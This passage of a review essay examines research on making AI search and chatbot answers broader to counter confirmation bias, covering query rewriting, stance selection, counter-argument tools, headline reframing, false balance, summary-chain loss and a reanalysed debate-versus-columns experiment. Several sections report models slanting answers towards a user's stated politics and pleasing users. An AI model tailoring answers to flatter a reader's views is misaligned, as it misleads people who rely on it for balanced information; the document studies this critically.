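| Ageing and thinking (793) | A chatbot answer instructed to cover pros, cons and several perspectives | 3.40 | 3.98 |

Both versions of the chatbot had a limit of about 250 words, so extra length alone does not explain why the balanced answer worked. People in all three studies found the broader results about as useful and relevant as the ordinary ones.

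Leung and Urminsky describe these results as belief updating, but a change in the average does not show that anyone became less biased. In another caffeine study, with 333 people, those who saw only results about benefits ended with the most positive beliefs. If the goal were a higher average, that one-sided list would have done better than the balanced one.

The averages probably rose because the ordinary results leaned negative. In that same study, people who saw results for their own search terms ended up with beliefs about as negative as those of people who saw only risks. The researchers also found that Google's results for the most common caffeine searches leaned negative. Broadening the results seems to have corrected this tilt, which is useful but different from reducing the influence of prior beliefs. If half of all readers start out hostile to an idea and half favourable, and a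 balanced answer moves both groups one point towards the middle, the average will not change, even though the system has worked as intended.

The usefulness ratings also need caution because each participant saw only one version, so nobody turned down an agreeable answer in favour of a balanced one. That choice may be harder on politics. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected seven approval ratings for each of 29,736 readings of AI responses on 20 political issues. It measured how much approval a model loses when it gives a balanced response instead of taking the reader's side. It treats that loss as a sign of how tempted people would be to switch to a model that agrees with them, in which case the balanced answers could no longer help them.

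### Political topics and newer models

Caffeine is not a partisan subject. The ageing studies came closer to one, since they drew on the debate about President Biden's age, but Leung and Urminsky left his name out to avoid triggering party loyalties. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that people searching on contentious issues would probably give quite different reasons for searching, and in Scientific American, Leung limited her optimism to "the topics we tested".

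Voters may not slant their political searches much. *Searching differently?* analysed search queries on immigration and climate change from 1,994 Dutch survey respondents. The wording was related to people's political positions, but in different ways for the two issues. In *Google, how should I vote?*, Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues (2026) surveyed Swiss citizens before votes on retirement policy in 2024 and found no direct evidence of selective exposure in their queries. Perhaps a coming vote prompts people to look up what a proposal says before they look for reasons to support it. Neither survey examined chatbot conversations, where Sharma and colleagues found the most slant.

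Slanted answers do seem to affect views on policy, though. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health issues. Compared with a page that had no AI summary, a summary stressing benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and one stressing harms made them less favourable by 0.27. The harm summaries also reduced support for related policies by 0.23 standard deviations, but the benefit summaries did not reliably raise it.

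*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The slant of the AI's information strongly affected attitudes towards this voting method, and flattering the reader had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected, which suggests that slanted answers matter most on political questions that voters have not thought much about. They may have less influence on views about abortion or gun control because of party loyalties.

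Newer models still follow the slant of political questions. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put matched questions to ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on ten contentious topics in three countries. Some pairs differed only in loaded vocabulary, such as "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants". Others included a political premise, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. On a five-point scale of political stance, changing the vocabulary shifted the models' answers by 0.74 points on average, and changing the premise shifted them by 1.14.

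The question's vocabulary sometimes reversed which side a model took, in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for the three closed models. In free text, the format closest to ordinary use, the closed models switched sides in only 1.2% of pairs. Premises had a stronger effect, moving the closed models' free-text answers by 0.70 to 1.79 points, although Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note that a model may just be discussing the premise it was given. The researchers did not test how these answers affected readers.

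They also found that models gave more liberal answers to the same survey question when the user had described herself as liberal, and more conservative answers when she had described herself as conservative. The gap was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six deployed assistants and found that they vary in this tendency. A neutral question may therefore still get a slanted answer if the system remembers the reader's politics.

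The strongest reason to doubt that broader answers would bring political opponents together comes from *DeliberationBench* (2026). It compared 4,088 conversations with LLMs about policy with earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue together and report their views before and after. The LLM conversations changed beliefs, and 44% of participants said that discussing US political issues with an LLM had changed their views. But the study found no evidence that these conversations brought the parties closer together, as the deliberative polls had. It did not compare narrow answers with broad ones, so it did not directly test whether broader answers would reduce the divide.

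No one has yet run a version of the fourth caffeine study on a partisan topic, with a current model and with beliefs measured before and after. Such a study may be coming, since Leung said in Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias* that her team is extending the work to more politically charged areas.

### Ways to widen the answer

A designer can change the query, the list of results or the written answer, and rewriting the query is the earliest of these interventions. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing search engine changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that the narrow search effect disappeared on the topics where Bing did this. Bing did not do it consistently, and the effect remained for caffeine. This was a comparison between topics, not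 a randomised test, but it fits the rest of the evidence. An LLM can also rewrite many queries cheaply.

For the student-debt reader, the system might search for "benefits and costs of student loan forgiveness". It would also need to remove loaded words, since a query about the pros and cons of a "bailout" is still slanted. It would then need to keep the original slant from returning when the model writes the answer. The chatbots that Sharma and colleagues built passed the whole conversation to the model along with the retrieved passages, as many products do, so the model still had the reader's own wording at that stage.

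Slanted questions are harder to handle when a system carries out the whole search for the reader. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a wrong hypothesis before they searched a balanced set of sources. The worst-affected model's accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points. The models went wrong at different stages. Searches by GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol returned opposing sources less often. Qwen3-Next still found most of them but opened far fewer, and Haiku went wrong even after opening them. When the hypothesis came from the user, the models may have been deferring to her rather than showing a bias of their own, but she gets a worse answer either way. Designers should check which pages an agent opens as well as its search queries.

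Mixing narrow and broad results is gentler, because the reader still gets what she asked for. But there is less evidence for it, which comes from 193 people who used an alternating list to look up caffeine. Readers can also skip the added results. Even on Rieger and colleagues' evenly split results pages, people clicked somewhat more often on results that supported their own side. Xu and colleagues found that an AI summary affected attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, so a slanted summary above a balanced list of links could undo much of the list's benefit.

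Instructing the model to answer broadly takes the least work, and it keeps the reader from picking out only an agreeable link. Sharma and colleagues told their chatbot to be neutral, whereas Leung and Urminsky told theirs to cover pros, cons and multiple perspectives. Asking for coverage seems better, because a neutral summary of one-sided passages is still one-sided. But if the search has returned only one side, the model must supply the other from memory, without sources that the reader can check. For political questions, it is probably safest to broaden the search first and then tell the model to present the substance of each side's case.

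Another option is to let readers decide whether to widen their results. In a small survey by Leung and Urminsky, 84% of 101 people said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. But it is easy to say yes in a survey, and Urminsky suspects that people might not press the button very often. Readers would also have to notice that their results are narrow, which users of the agreeing chatbot mostly did not. Showing broad results by default, with an easy way to narrow them, would reach more of the people who need them.

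This default should not apply to every question. Urminsky gives the example of someone who asks where Barack Obama was born. A search engine that broadens this query may bring in conspiracy sites claiming he was born in Kenya, leaving the reader worse informed than a direct answer would have. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that broadening helps only to the extent that the added material is as good as what the reader would have seen anyway.

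## Choosing, sourcing and wording the opposing arguments

A system that adds opposing arguments to its answer still has to choose which ones. Suppose the student-debt reader, who supports forgiveness, could hear from two opponents. One is a taxpayer who thinks it costs too much. The other campaigns for free tuition and thinks forgiveness lets colleges keep charging high fees. If the system shows her only the taxpayer's argument, she misses the other, which she may never have considered.

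### Deciding which view counts as "other"

Two-stance retrieval sorts arguments into for and against. Some systems use a finer score, for instance from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). Either way, the taxpayer and the campaigner could get the same label. An alternative is to split the issue into concepts and record a stance on each:

| Concept | Reader | Taxpayer | Campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|
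| Cancelling existing debt | For | Against | Against |
| Public spending on education | For | Against | For |
| High college fees | Neutral | Neutral | Against |

The reader differs from each opponent on two of the three concepts, but not on the same two.

Tarvirdians and colleagues compared the two methods in their study of views on hunting. Each participant first wrote down an opinion, and the system converted it into either a single score or stances on five concepts, such as hunters and outdoor activity. The system then chose five views, one at a time, from 364 arguments that people had posted on Debate.org. It used two quantities:

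distance = steps between the view and the reader's own on the five-point scale, or the number of concepts on which they differ

novelty = number of stances in the view that no earlier view in the session contained

The system picked the most novel view within a maximum distance, and if several tied, it picked the one closest to the reader.

With a single score, just over half of the views this rule showed people (82 of 155) had the same score as their own opinion. At the start of a session every view was equally novel, so the tie-break chose one that matched the reader's opinion. After a few views from other points on the scale, nothing within the permitted distance was new, and the system usually went back to matching views. To show people other opinions more often, a designer could set a minimum distance as well as a maximum.

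The concept method gave a wider range of views. Its second view was as far from the reader as the limit allowed in 27 of 32 sessions. Its five views covered an average of 13.7 of the 15 possible pairings of a concept with a stance, compared with 11.0 for the single score. Some of this advantage arose because the concept version of the rule rewarded the same pairings that the researchers counted.

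But a wider range of views did not clearly help people understand them. When participants later labelled a view's stances from memory, the concept group scored only slightly higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reasons in their written answers were no deeper.

People understood concepts about as accurately when the view opposed their own (51%) as when it agreed (56%). Accuracy fell to 35%, barely above chance, when they or the view had no position. The campaigner's point about fees may therefore be both the most useful argument for the student-debt reader and the easiest to miss, so the system should probably explain it at some length.

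There is also a case against picking the most distant view available. In the concept group, the odds of a correct answer fell by about a third for each additional concept on which a view differed from the reader's. Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest aiming for a particular distance and then choosing the most novel view at that distance, which requires more information than a for-or-against label provides. Nobody has tested this on readers, but it seems a sensible default. Letting readers pick the opposing characters would reintroduce selective exposure.

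### Getting a varied set of arguments

An LLM can supply arguments that a search misses if a designer asks it for several reasons on each side. *AutoJourn* (2026), which describes a system for automated journalism, used GPT-4o to write six agreeing or disagreeing opinions on each statement and measured how much the reasons differed in meaning. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt made the reasons slightly less varied, so the demonstration left retrieval out. This seems the wrong choice for political questions, because readers gain little from slightly more varied arguments if they can't check them.

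Designers often try to get more variety by running several copies of a model, called agents, and giving each a different role. In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons typically gave the agents carefully written roles and the single model a generic prompt, so any advantage for the agents could have come from the prompts.

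The researchers used the same prompts throughout to make the comparison fairer. For each of 300 open-ended questions, such as what would happen if humans could read minds, a model first listed 2 to 16 perspectives. The researchers then obtained one answer per perspective in three ways: separate agents wrote one answer each without access to the others, a model wrote the answers one at a time with access to the earlier ones, or a model wrote them all in a single pass. Each method ran for four rounds, with all earlier answers available from the second round on.

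They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct answers in a set:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λ values are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the answers, scaled to add up to 1. Two answers score 1 if they are identical, about 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5, and 2 if they are unrelated.

The single pass produced the most variety with all three models tested, and the separate agents produced the least. The agents often wrote overlapping answers in the first round, but their answers became more varied once they had access to one another's work. When the researchers divided a fixed number of answers among more agents, variety mostly fell. For eight answers, the separate agents cost 4.5 times as much as the single pass, and the one-at-a-time method cost 5.7 times as much.

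Cui and colleagues hypothesize that a model writing a list may follow the human convention that each item should add something new. They also checked whether variety made the answers less logical. An automated screen of about 210,000 answers flagged only 74 for logical errors, and 81% of those came from the separate agents. The screen did not check whether the answers were true.

These were creativity questions, and a strange argument can raise the Vendi score without strengthening the case for any position. All the agents in a comparison also ran on the same model, so the results are weak evidence about mixing models from different companies. Still, adding agents to a multi-persona debate may not add points of view. It would take less computation to have one model list the distinct positions first, then write the characters' lines from that list.

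### Counter-arguments beside an article

Readers of an opinion piece may never look for a reply to it. *ArguMentor* (Pitre and Luther, 2024) presents a tool that highlights the main claims in an article and displays a generated counter-argument to each one on the same page. Pitre and Luther fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a collection of rebuttals to generate these counter-arguments. Readers can also ask a chatbot about the article or argue with a bot that takes the other side.

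Pitre and Luther had 24 people read two opinion pieces each, one without the tool and one with it, on the US election, stock buybacks or feminism. The participants then put the article away and listed as many claims and counter-arguments as they could. They listed more counter-arguments with the tool, from 60% more on economics to 250% more on social issues. Three experienced debaters compared counter-arguments written with and without the tool. All three agreed in 35 of 48 comparisons, and in 71% of those they preferred the counter-argument written after using the tool.

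The gains are probably inflated. Everyone read without the tool first, so by the second article they had practised the test and knew they would have to list counter-arguments. They had also just read some counter-arguments, although Pitre and Luther report that people mostly added their own details instead of repeating them. All 24 participants gave the tool the highest score for helpfulness, which suggests some politeness, but they were lukewarm about using it daily (2.88 out of 5). The study did not measure beliefs. It suggests that counter-arguments in the margin help readers state the other side's case, which is a worthwhile result, but it does not suggest that readers weigh that case more fairly.

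People spent over half their time on the highlighted claims and counter-arguments, and less than 10% on the two chatbots. They said the chatbots took too long or the topic did not interest them enough, though people who cared about a topic liked the debating bot. Most readers will therefore see only the arguments already on the page.

### Rewriting the other side's news

An LLM can reword an existing opposing argument, rather than add a new one, so that people who disagree with it will consider it. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this with ten opinion headlines and teasers from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. They chose the ones that conservatives had trusted least in an earlier test. Participants saw some headlines in their original wording and others rewritten by OpenAI's o3-mini.

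In the first experiment, with 176 conservatives, the model replaced only emotive words. It changed "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" to his "new criticism" of it, and "license to discriminate" to "permission to discriminate". In the second, with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, the model could rephrase whole sentences in a more conservative style. It rewrote the same headline to say that Trump's "recent stance" was "viewed as permitting discrimination".

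Feroz and Kunst also ran both experiments on simulated readers. They gave an LLM each participant's age, sex, race and questionnaire scores and asked it to respond as that person. The table shows how much each kind of rewriting changed conservatives' average ratings. Perceived bias runs from 0 to 6 and the other ratings from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Word swaps, real readers | Word swaps, simulated readers | Reframing, real readers | Reframing, simulated readers |
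|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Open to considering the view | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Word swaps had no statistically detectable effect on real readers. Reframing headlines improved all four ratings among conservatives, and liberals rated the reframed headlines no worse than the originals. The gains were largest among people with little trust in the media.

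A separate group of conservatives, who saw both versions side by side, did rate the word-swapped headlines slightly less biased (59.4 against 63.1 out of 100). A designer comparing drafts might therefore see an improvement that a reader who sees only one version would not notice.

Simulated readers would have misled a designer even more. All six OpenAI models used in the simulations predicted that word swaps would work. Three of the six predicted that reframing would put liberals off, which did not happen. All six predicted that reframing would work best on people with a strong political identity, which the human data did not support. Newer models were not reliably better: GPT-5 made the largest overestimates on three of the four ratings in the second experiment. Simulated readers may help find obvious problems in a draft, but they can't replace a test on people.

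Reframing may also have worked partly by weakening the argument. The original headline says that the policy licenses discrimination. The new one attributes that opinion to unnamed people, and its teaser says only that the change "could" permit discriminatory practices. When other conservatives compared the originals with the reframed versions, they reported a change in the factual claims in 38% of their judgements, against 24% for the word swaps. The results held after Feroz and Kunst adjusted for how similar in meaning people judged each pair to be. But with only ten headlines, that adjustment can't rule out that conservatives trusted the new versions more because those versions made weaker claims.

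The experiments found greater openness but did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Feroz and Kunst warn that the same technique would also make readers more receptive to false stories, so they recommend rewriting only material that someone has checked.

Readers may also react to the fact that an AI wrote an argument, whatever it says. Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Deepen the Divide?*, registered a trial of this at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). They planned to show 512 people AI-generated and human-written articles on six controversial issues. Participants would also choose among four titles on each issue, one for each combination of author and stance. Only half would see labels for the source, which should separate the effect of the label from differences in the writing. They scheduled the experiment for 29 April to 7 May 2026, but the registry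 entry, dated 29 April, lists the trial as in development and contains no results.

### Weak arguments and invented evidence

An opposing argument can be too weak to influence a reader. One ArguMentor user found a counter-argument "a bit weak" because it missed recent details about the election, although he said it prompted him to think of others. Pitre and Luther argue that even poor counter-arguments give readers a chance to think of others. That may be true of someone who has to list counter-arguments for a study, but an ordinary reader could just as easily decide that the other side has nothing better to offer.

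A weakly presented argument can be hard to spot when each sentence is fair on its own. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists signs that an answer favours one side. Such an answer may demand caveats and rigorous evidence for one side's claims but not for the other's. It may quote a "respected analyst" on one side and a "partisan blogger" on the other, or answer a criticism by pointing to something the critics did. A designer can check for these signs by counting the caveats, named sources and direct replies that each side receives. The check matters more if the model has a political lean and writes one side better.

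The prompt can help too. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) proposes first balancing the documents a system retrieves, then instructing the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally and not to accept a document's conclusion just because the document is longer or more strongly worded. This adds almost no computation because it needs no extra call to the model. But the model can only weigh the evidence it is given, and a search may return a poor article for one side and an excellent one for the other. A useful check would be to ask people who hold a view whether they would be willing to defend the system's version of it.

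Invented evidence, such as a made-up study, can make an argument look stronger than it is. It can appear as an untraceable statistic or quotation. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* also lists a vaguer sign, phrases such as "experts agree" or "critics say" with no name attached. ArguMentor's model generated counter-arguments without retrieved sources, and Pitre and Luther acknowledge that these counter-arguments might contain misinformation. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, readers' reasons for disliking AI answers on politics included missing citations and unreliable sources.

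The usual remedy is to make the model answer only from retrieved documents and tie each substantive claim to one of them, as the basic prompt in *Factual Yet One-Sided* does. That makes claims easier to check, though the system still needs balanced sources. Prompt rules alone are not enough. Feroz and Kunst told their model not to add or remove facts, but many readers still thought it had changed the claims, so someone should compare the finished text with its sources.

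### False balance

A system that tries hard to be fair can create false balance by presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of bias in journalism, quotes a writer who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii because nobody has proved otherwise, but who says it is fine for others to keep questioning it. The catalogue notes that interest groups can exploit the habit of quoting both sides. A tobacco executive once called doubt "the best means of competing with the body of fact".

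Readers object to both false balance and one-sidedness (*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*). A designer who responds only to complaints about one-sided answers could easily make false balance worse. The reverse error is to present a disputed opinion as universally accepted, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* calls validation through false consensus.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who expressed scepticism about the science. None slipped into false balance, even though chatbots tend to please the people they talk to. A Llama model asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often as before, while a Mistral model hardly changed its answers. But repeating that scientists agree may not help a sceptic much, who probably needs to see the evidence behind the agreement.

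To reduce false balance, a system can separate questions of value from questions of fact. It should present both sides fully when a reader asks whether the government should cancel student debt. If the reader asks whether forgiveness would mostly help people on low incomes, the system should report what the better studies found and how certain the findings are. It can also include a relevant minority view and say how much support that view has.

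It is difficult to decide which questions are open. *Factual Yet One-Sided* tells the model to reflect disagreement when a question is "genuinely contested", which leaves that decision to the model. People often disagree about whether the evidence has settled a political question. The system should therefore show the evidence behind its judgement, so that readers who dispute the judgement can examine the evidence themselves.

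### Arguments lost between AI systems

Good arguments can also be lost after a system has found them. In many products, one model searches, another summarises the results and a third writes the answer. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied an extreme version of this process, modelled on the game of telephone. They passed texts through 100 successive copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each copy to share the important parts with the next, and repeated each chain 100 times.

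One text described three perspectives on how organisations should use personal data. By the last relay, an average of 0.91 of these perspectives remained, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged that the issue involved trade-offs. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 relays. The later texts often presented the subject as a framework with numbered parts instead of a disagreement between people. Qualifications disappeared especially quickly, with hedged wording in a news story having a half-life of one relay.

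Two other texts, one on allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and one on hosting a controversial speaker at a university, each contained four arguments. Ghafouri and Ferrara had classed two arguments in each text as strong and two as weak, meaning less likely to come to mind or persuade people. After 100 relays, the texts kept 25% of the key content from strong arguments and 14% from weak ones. They kept supporting and opposing arguments about equally well.

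Arguments lost content more because they competed with other arguments than because they were weak. The environmental argument for apartments kept 34% of its content when it went through the chain of summaries alone, but 14% when it shared a text with the other three arguments. A chain of summaries may therefore keep both sides but drop the less familiar reasons on each, including the kind the tuition campaigner would give.

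The researchers then gave either the original or the relayed text to about 200 people for each kind of content. Agreement that the text about the campus speaker presented both sides fairly was 6.46 on a seven-point scale among readers of the original and 4.46 among readers of the relayed version. Support for hosting the speaker was about the same in both groups, but readers of the relayed version were less confident in their position and gave more importance to safety. These readers noticed the imbalance, but in a separate test people found relayed texts about artificial sweeteners more credible than the originals, so a reader may trust a polished summary without knowing what it left out.

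No ordinary product passes a text through 100 models, and the experiment's instruction to share "the important parts" encouraged each model to leave things out. The experiment also used only one model family and checked whether arguments survived mostly by searching for keywords, which can miss an argument that has been reworded. But the losses early in the chain suggest that even short chains are worth checking.

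Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test any remedies. One sensible precaution is to give the original passages, rather than a summary of a summary, to the model that writes the final answer. Another is to list each argument separately with its source and qualifications, and pass the list along unchanged. The system can then compare its final answer with the list and restore anything missing.

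## Choosing the format: a debate between AI characters or two columns of evidence

A system with good arguments on both sides still has to choose how to present them. It could show the student-debt reader two columns, with reasons for forgiveness on the left and reasons against it on the right, or a debate between a recent graduate, a taxpayer and a college administrator. The debate sounds more engaging and lets each side answer the other, but it takes more computation and gives the model more ways to favor one side. Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a debate is worth these drawbacks, and they have drawn two different conclusions from the same experiment.

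### How the two systems work

The debate system prompts GPT-4 to create a roundtable of five characters who represent the key perspectives on the reader's topic. The model writes a title, a short background and an emoji for each character. The prompt requests titles instead of names because readers might mistake a named character for a real person. It also tells the model to leave the character's stance out of the background, since tying opinions to backgrounds could produce stereotypes.

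A reader choosing her first cast of characters may see an aerospace engineer and a resource economist, and has to guess what each thinks about colonising space until they start to speak. The prompts do not specify equal numbers of supporters and opponents.

For each character's turn, the model receives the topic, the character's description and the transcript so far, and writes at most 200 words in bullet points. After every character has spoken, the reader can drop, edit or add characters and start another round. If she asks for a new character, the model also receives the list of current characters so that it can add a different perspective. She can give any argument a thumbs up or down, and a summary tab collects the arguments she has rated.

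ArgumentSearch, the two-column system, has no characters and no rounds. The reader can ignore the opposing column, but she cannot delete it.

### The experiment and its main results

The 40 participants, aged 18 to 34, came to a university laboratory. Each explored four topics with the debate and four with the columns, starting with a randomly chosen system. The topics were yes-or-no questions from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments on public controversies. For each topic, twenty people used the debate and twenty used the columns. At the end, participants filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency towards confirmation bias and gave an interview.

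Readers spent 52.4% of their viewing time on opposing arguments with the debate and 54.5% with the columns. The belief change score, which is higher when readers move further from their original side, averaged 0.40 after the debate and 0.47 after the columns. Both differences slightly favoured the columns, but neither was statistically significant.

The belief changes were small in both systems. A reader who moves one step on the five-step stance scale, with confidence steady at 4 out of 5, scores 4. An average of 0.40 is equivalent to one reader in ten making that change and the rest not changing at all. The study was too small to show that the two formats work equally well, but it gives no reason to expect a debate to do better.

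The debate format looks worst on selective exposure. Readers ended up with about one fewer opposing character than agreeing characters, though GPT-4 may have caused some of that gap. Five characters with clear stances cannot be split evenly, so if GPT-4 offered a reader three who agreed with her and two who did not, she would have one fewer opponent even if she kept all five.

People who chose more opponents also changed their beliefs more, with a correlation of 0.38. But Shi and colleagues let participants choose their own casts, and open-minded readers may both invite more opponents and change their minds more easily, whatever they read. Researchers would have to assign the casts at random to find out whether adding opponents causes people to change their beliefs.

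### Why the earlier versions reached a different conclusion

Shi and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2024. In the earlier versions, they concluded that the debate "significantly reduces confirmation bias" and did so better than ArgumentSearch. In September 2025 they replaced the analysis and dropped that conclusion. The experiment was the same, with 40 participants, eight topics and ArgumentSearch as the comparison.

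| | Earlier versions | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Test of attention | Opposing against agreeing arguments, separately within each system | Share of attention to opposing arguments, compared between systems |
| Result | Significant gap with the debate, no significant gap with the columns | 0.524 with the debate, 0.545 with the columns, no significant difference |
| Test of belief change | Movement for or against the proposal | Movement away from the reader's original side |
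| Result | −0.34 with the debate, 0.30 with the columns, a significant difference | 0.40 with the debate, 0.47 with the columns, no significant difference |

The original attention analysis made the common statistical mistake of comparing the significance of two results without testing the difference between them. Readers spent 16% more time on opposing arguments than on agreeing ones in the debate, a significant gap, and 10% more in the columns, which was not significant. The team took this as evidence that the debate drew more attention to the other side, but two gaps can be almost the same size even if only one is significant.

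On those averages, readers gave about 54% of their attention to opposing arguments in the debate and 52% in the columns. In the reanalysis, the columns have the higher share. Differences this small can change direction depending on which sessions are counted and how the analysis adjusts for the amount of text, so neither result means much.

Leaving out the one-sided debate sessions could alone have changed the result. The September version kept 225 of 312 sessions for its attention analysis. Suppose 110 debate sessions averaged 0.524 and ten more had only agreeing characters. Counting those ten as zero would lower the average to 0.48, turning a slight lean towards opposing arguments into a slight lean away from them. We don't know how many sessions were one-sided.

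The belief analysis had a more basic problem. The original score subtracted a person's stance before reading from her stance afterwards, regardless of which side she had started on. Someone who opposed a higher corporate tax and came to oppose it more strongly counted as "less supportive", just like a supporter who had begun to doubt. The score therefore could not show whether people had moved away from their initial views, although the researchers interpreted a shift towards "less supportive" that way.

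The results for each topic suggest what happened. This table shows how many of the 20 people in each cell became less or more supportive of a yes answer.

| Question | Columns: less / more | Debate: less / more |
|---|---|---|
| Use animals for scientific or commercial testing? | 2 / 6 | 3 / 2 |
| Colonise space? | 2 / 7 | 5 / 4 |
| Is vaping safe? | 2 / 1 | 4 / 0 |
| Should abortion be legal? | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
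| Raise the federal corporate income tax? | 4 / 3 | 13 / 2 |
| Introduce a universal basic income? | 2 / 8 | 1 / 6 |
| Ban TikTok in school? | 4 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Do violent video games contribute to youth violence? | 3 / 3 | 11 / 0 |

The questions on corporate tax and video games account for nearly all of the difference. On those two questions, 24 of 40 people became less supportive after the debate, compared with 7 of 40 after the columns. On the other six, 15 of 120 did after the debate and 12 of 120 after the columns. When the team rescored belief change by each reader's starting side, the debate's advantage disappeared.

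Views on abortion barely changed in either format. Only four of the 40 people changed their stance, and all four became more supportive of legal abortion. In the earlier analysis, each step up in familiarity with a topic, on a five-step scale, also cut the odds of a change in stance almost in half. Few students have probably made up their minds about corporate tax rates. If so, the format of the arguments may matter most on questions where readers hold the weakest opinions and confirmation bias does the least harm.

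### A debate can push readers to one side

Thirteen of 20 people moved against the corporate tax after a debate that the designers meant to be even-handed. Shi and colleagues suggest that the debate format exposed people to more counterarguments on policies that affect them personally. The casts of characters may also have been lopsided.

The earlier versions contain some evidence for this. A clustering analysis sorted the 156 debate sessions into three styles of use. The researchers called one group of 56 sessions "critical readers" because these readers spent the longest on each round and chose unusually many characters who opposed the proposal. This was the largest group for corporate tax and video games, but most sessions on space, abortion and basic income belonged to a group that leaned towards characters who supported the proposal.

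A personal reading habit of choosing opponents should not depend so heavily on the question. One participant even serves as the example of two styles, each on a different topic. It seems more likely that GPT-4 supplied more opponents for some questions than for others, and that readers' opinions followed the mix of characters they were given. This is only a hint, because the clusters were poorly separated (a silhouette coefficient of 0.17, where 1 would mean perfectly distinct groups). A designer could easily check it by having each character state a position and counting the positions before a reader sees the characters.

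A debate between AI characters may favour one side even when the sides are equal in number. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports experiments in which models played Republicans, Democrats and neutral participants. The Republican characters moved towards the neutral position as the debate went on, while the Democrats and neutrals mostly held theirs. A person who saw one side repeatedly concede might reasonably conclude that its case was weak, when the cause was the model's own political bias.

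That can't fully explain the result on corporate tax, where readers moved away from the position usually associated with the left. The order of speakers might also matter. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* found that the first speaker's party influenced the direction of the debate, while *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that the second of two debaters had a significant advantage when they spoke in turn. These findings are compatible because the first concerns how the characters' attitudes shift and the second concerns who persuades the judge. The second paper also found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held.

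A designer can reduce these problems by fixing each character's position for the whole debate, varying who speaks first, and having the characters write their opening statements without seeing each other's. Two columns can have similar problems, since a model can write one column better than the other and readers may start on the left. But uneven columns are much easier to spot than a character who concedes too much in a later round.

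### The buffering effect

The September version makes one claim in favour of the debate, that it has a "buffering effect" for people prone to bias. By this it means that the debate weakens the link between a person's tendency towards bias and her neglect of opposing arguments. However, the interaction behind this claim was not statistically significant.

The size of the effect is also wrong as reported. To model a share, which has to stay between 0 and 1, statisticians commonly use a curve such as

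share = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × tendency))

where *a*, the intercept, sets the general level and *b*, the slope, gives the effect of a person's tendency towards bias. A predicted share needs both numbers. Shi and colleagues converted slopes into shares without the intercept. On this curve, any negative slope then produces a share below 0.5, even if every reader in the study spent most of her time on the opposing side. They report a share of 0.415 where their model implies about 0.52. The first figure describes readers who neglect the other side, and the second describes readers who look at it slightly more than at their own.

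The earlier versions contain a weakly supported form of this claim. In the column format, but not in the debate, people's bias scores were related to how much they looked at the text overall. The researchers concluded that the columns "activate" confirmation bias. But confirmation bias would affect how people divided their time between agreeing and opposing arguments, and the scores had no detectable relationship with that division.

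Participants also filled in the bias questionnaire after all eight topics, so an hour of weighing arguments may have influenced their answers. A fair test would give the questionnaire first, recruit enough people with high scores, and specify the expected interaction in advance. For now there is no good evidence that debates help bias-prone readers in particular.

### Other studies with and without a comparison

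An earlier multi-persona system provides even less evidence of effectiveness. In *See Widely, Think Wisely*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a group of AI characters to counter filter bubbles, the narrowing of what people see when software selects it for them. They sorted users by whether they modified the characters, accepted the ones the system offered, or did some of both. This is useful for designers who want to know how people will use such characters. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the study had no baseline, so it can't show whether users would have done as well with a list of arguments.

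Studies of related questions have used stronger designs. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two preregistered randomised experiments in which small groups spent ten minutes discussing the use of AI in healthcare. In some groups, a bot introduced arguments that nobody had yet made. The researchers counted how many different arguments each participant mentioned from a list drawn up beforehand. The bot widened the range of arguments participants mentioned, even when they knew it was an AI.

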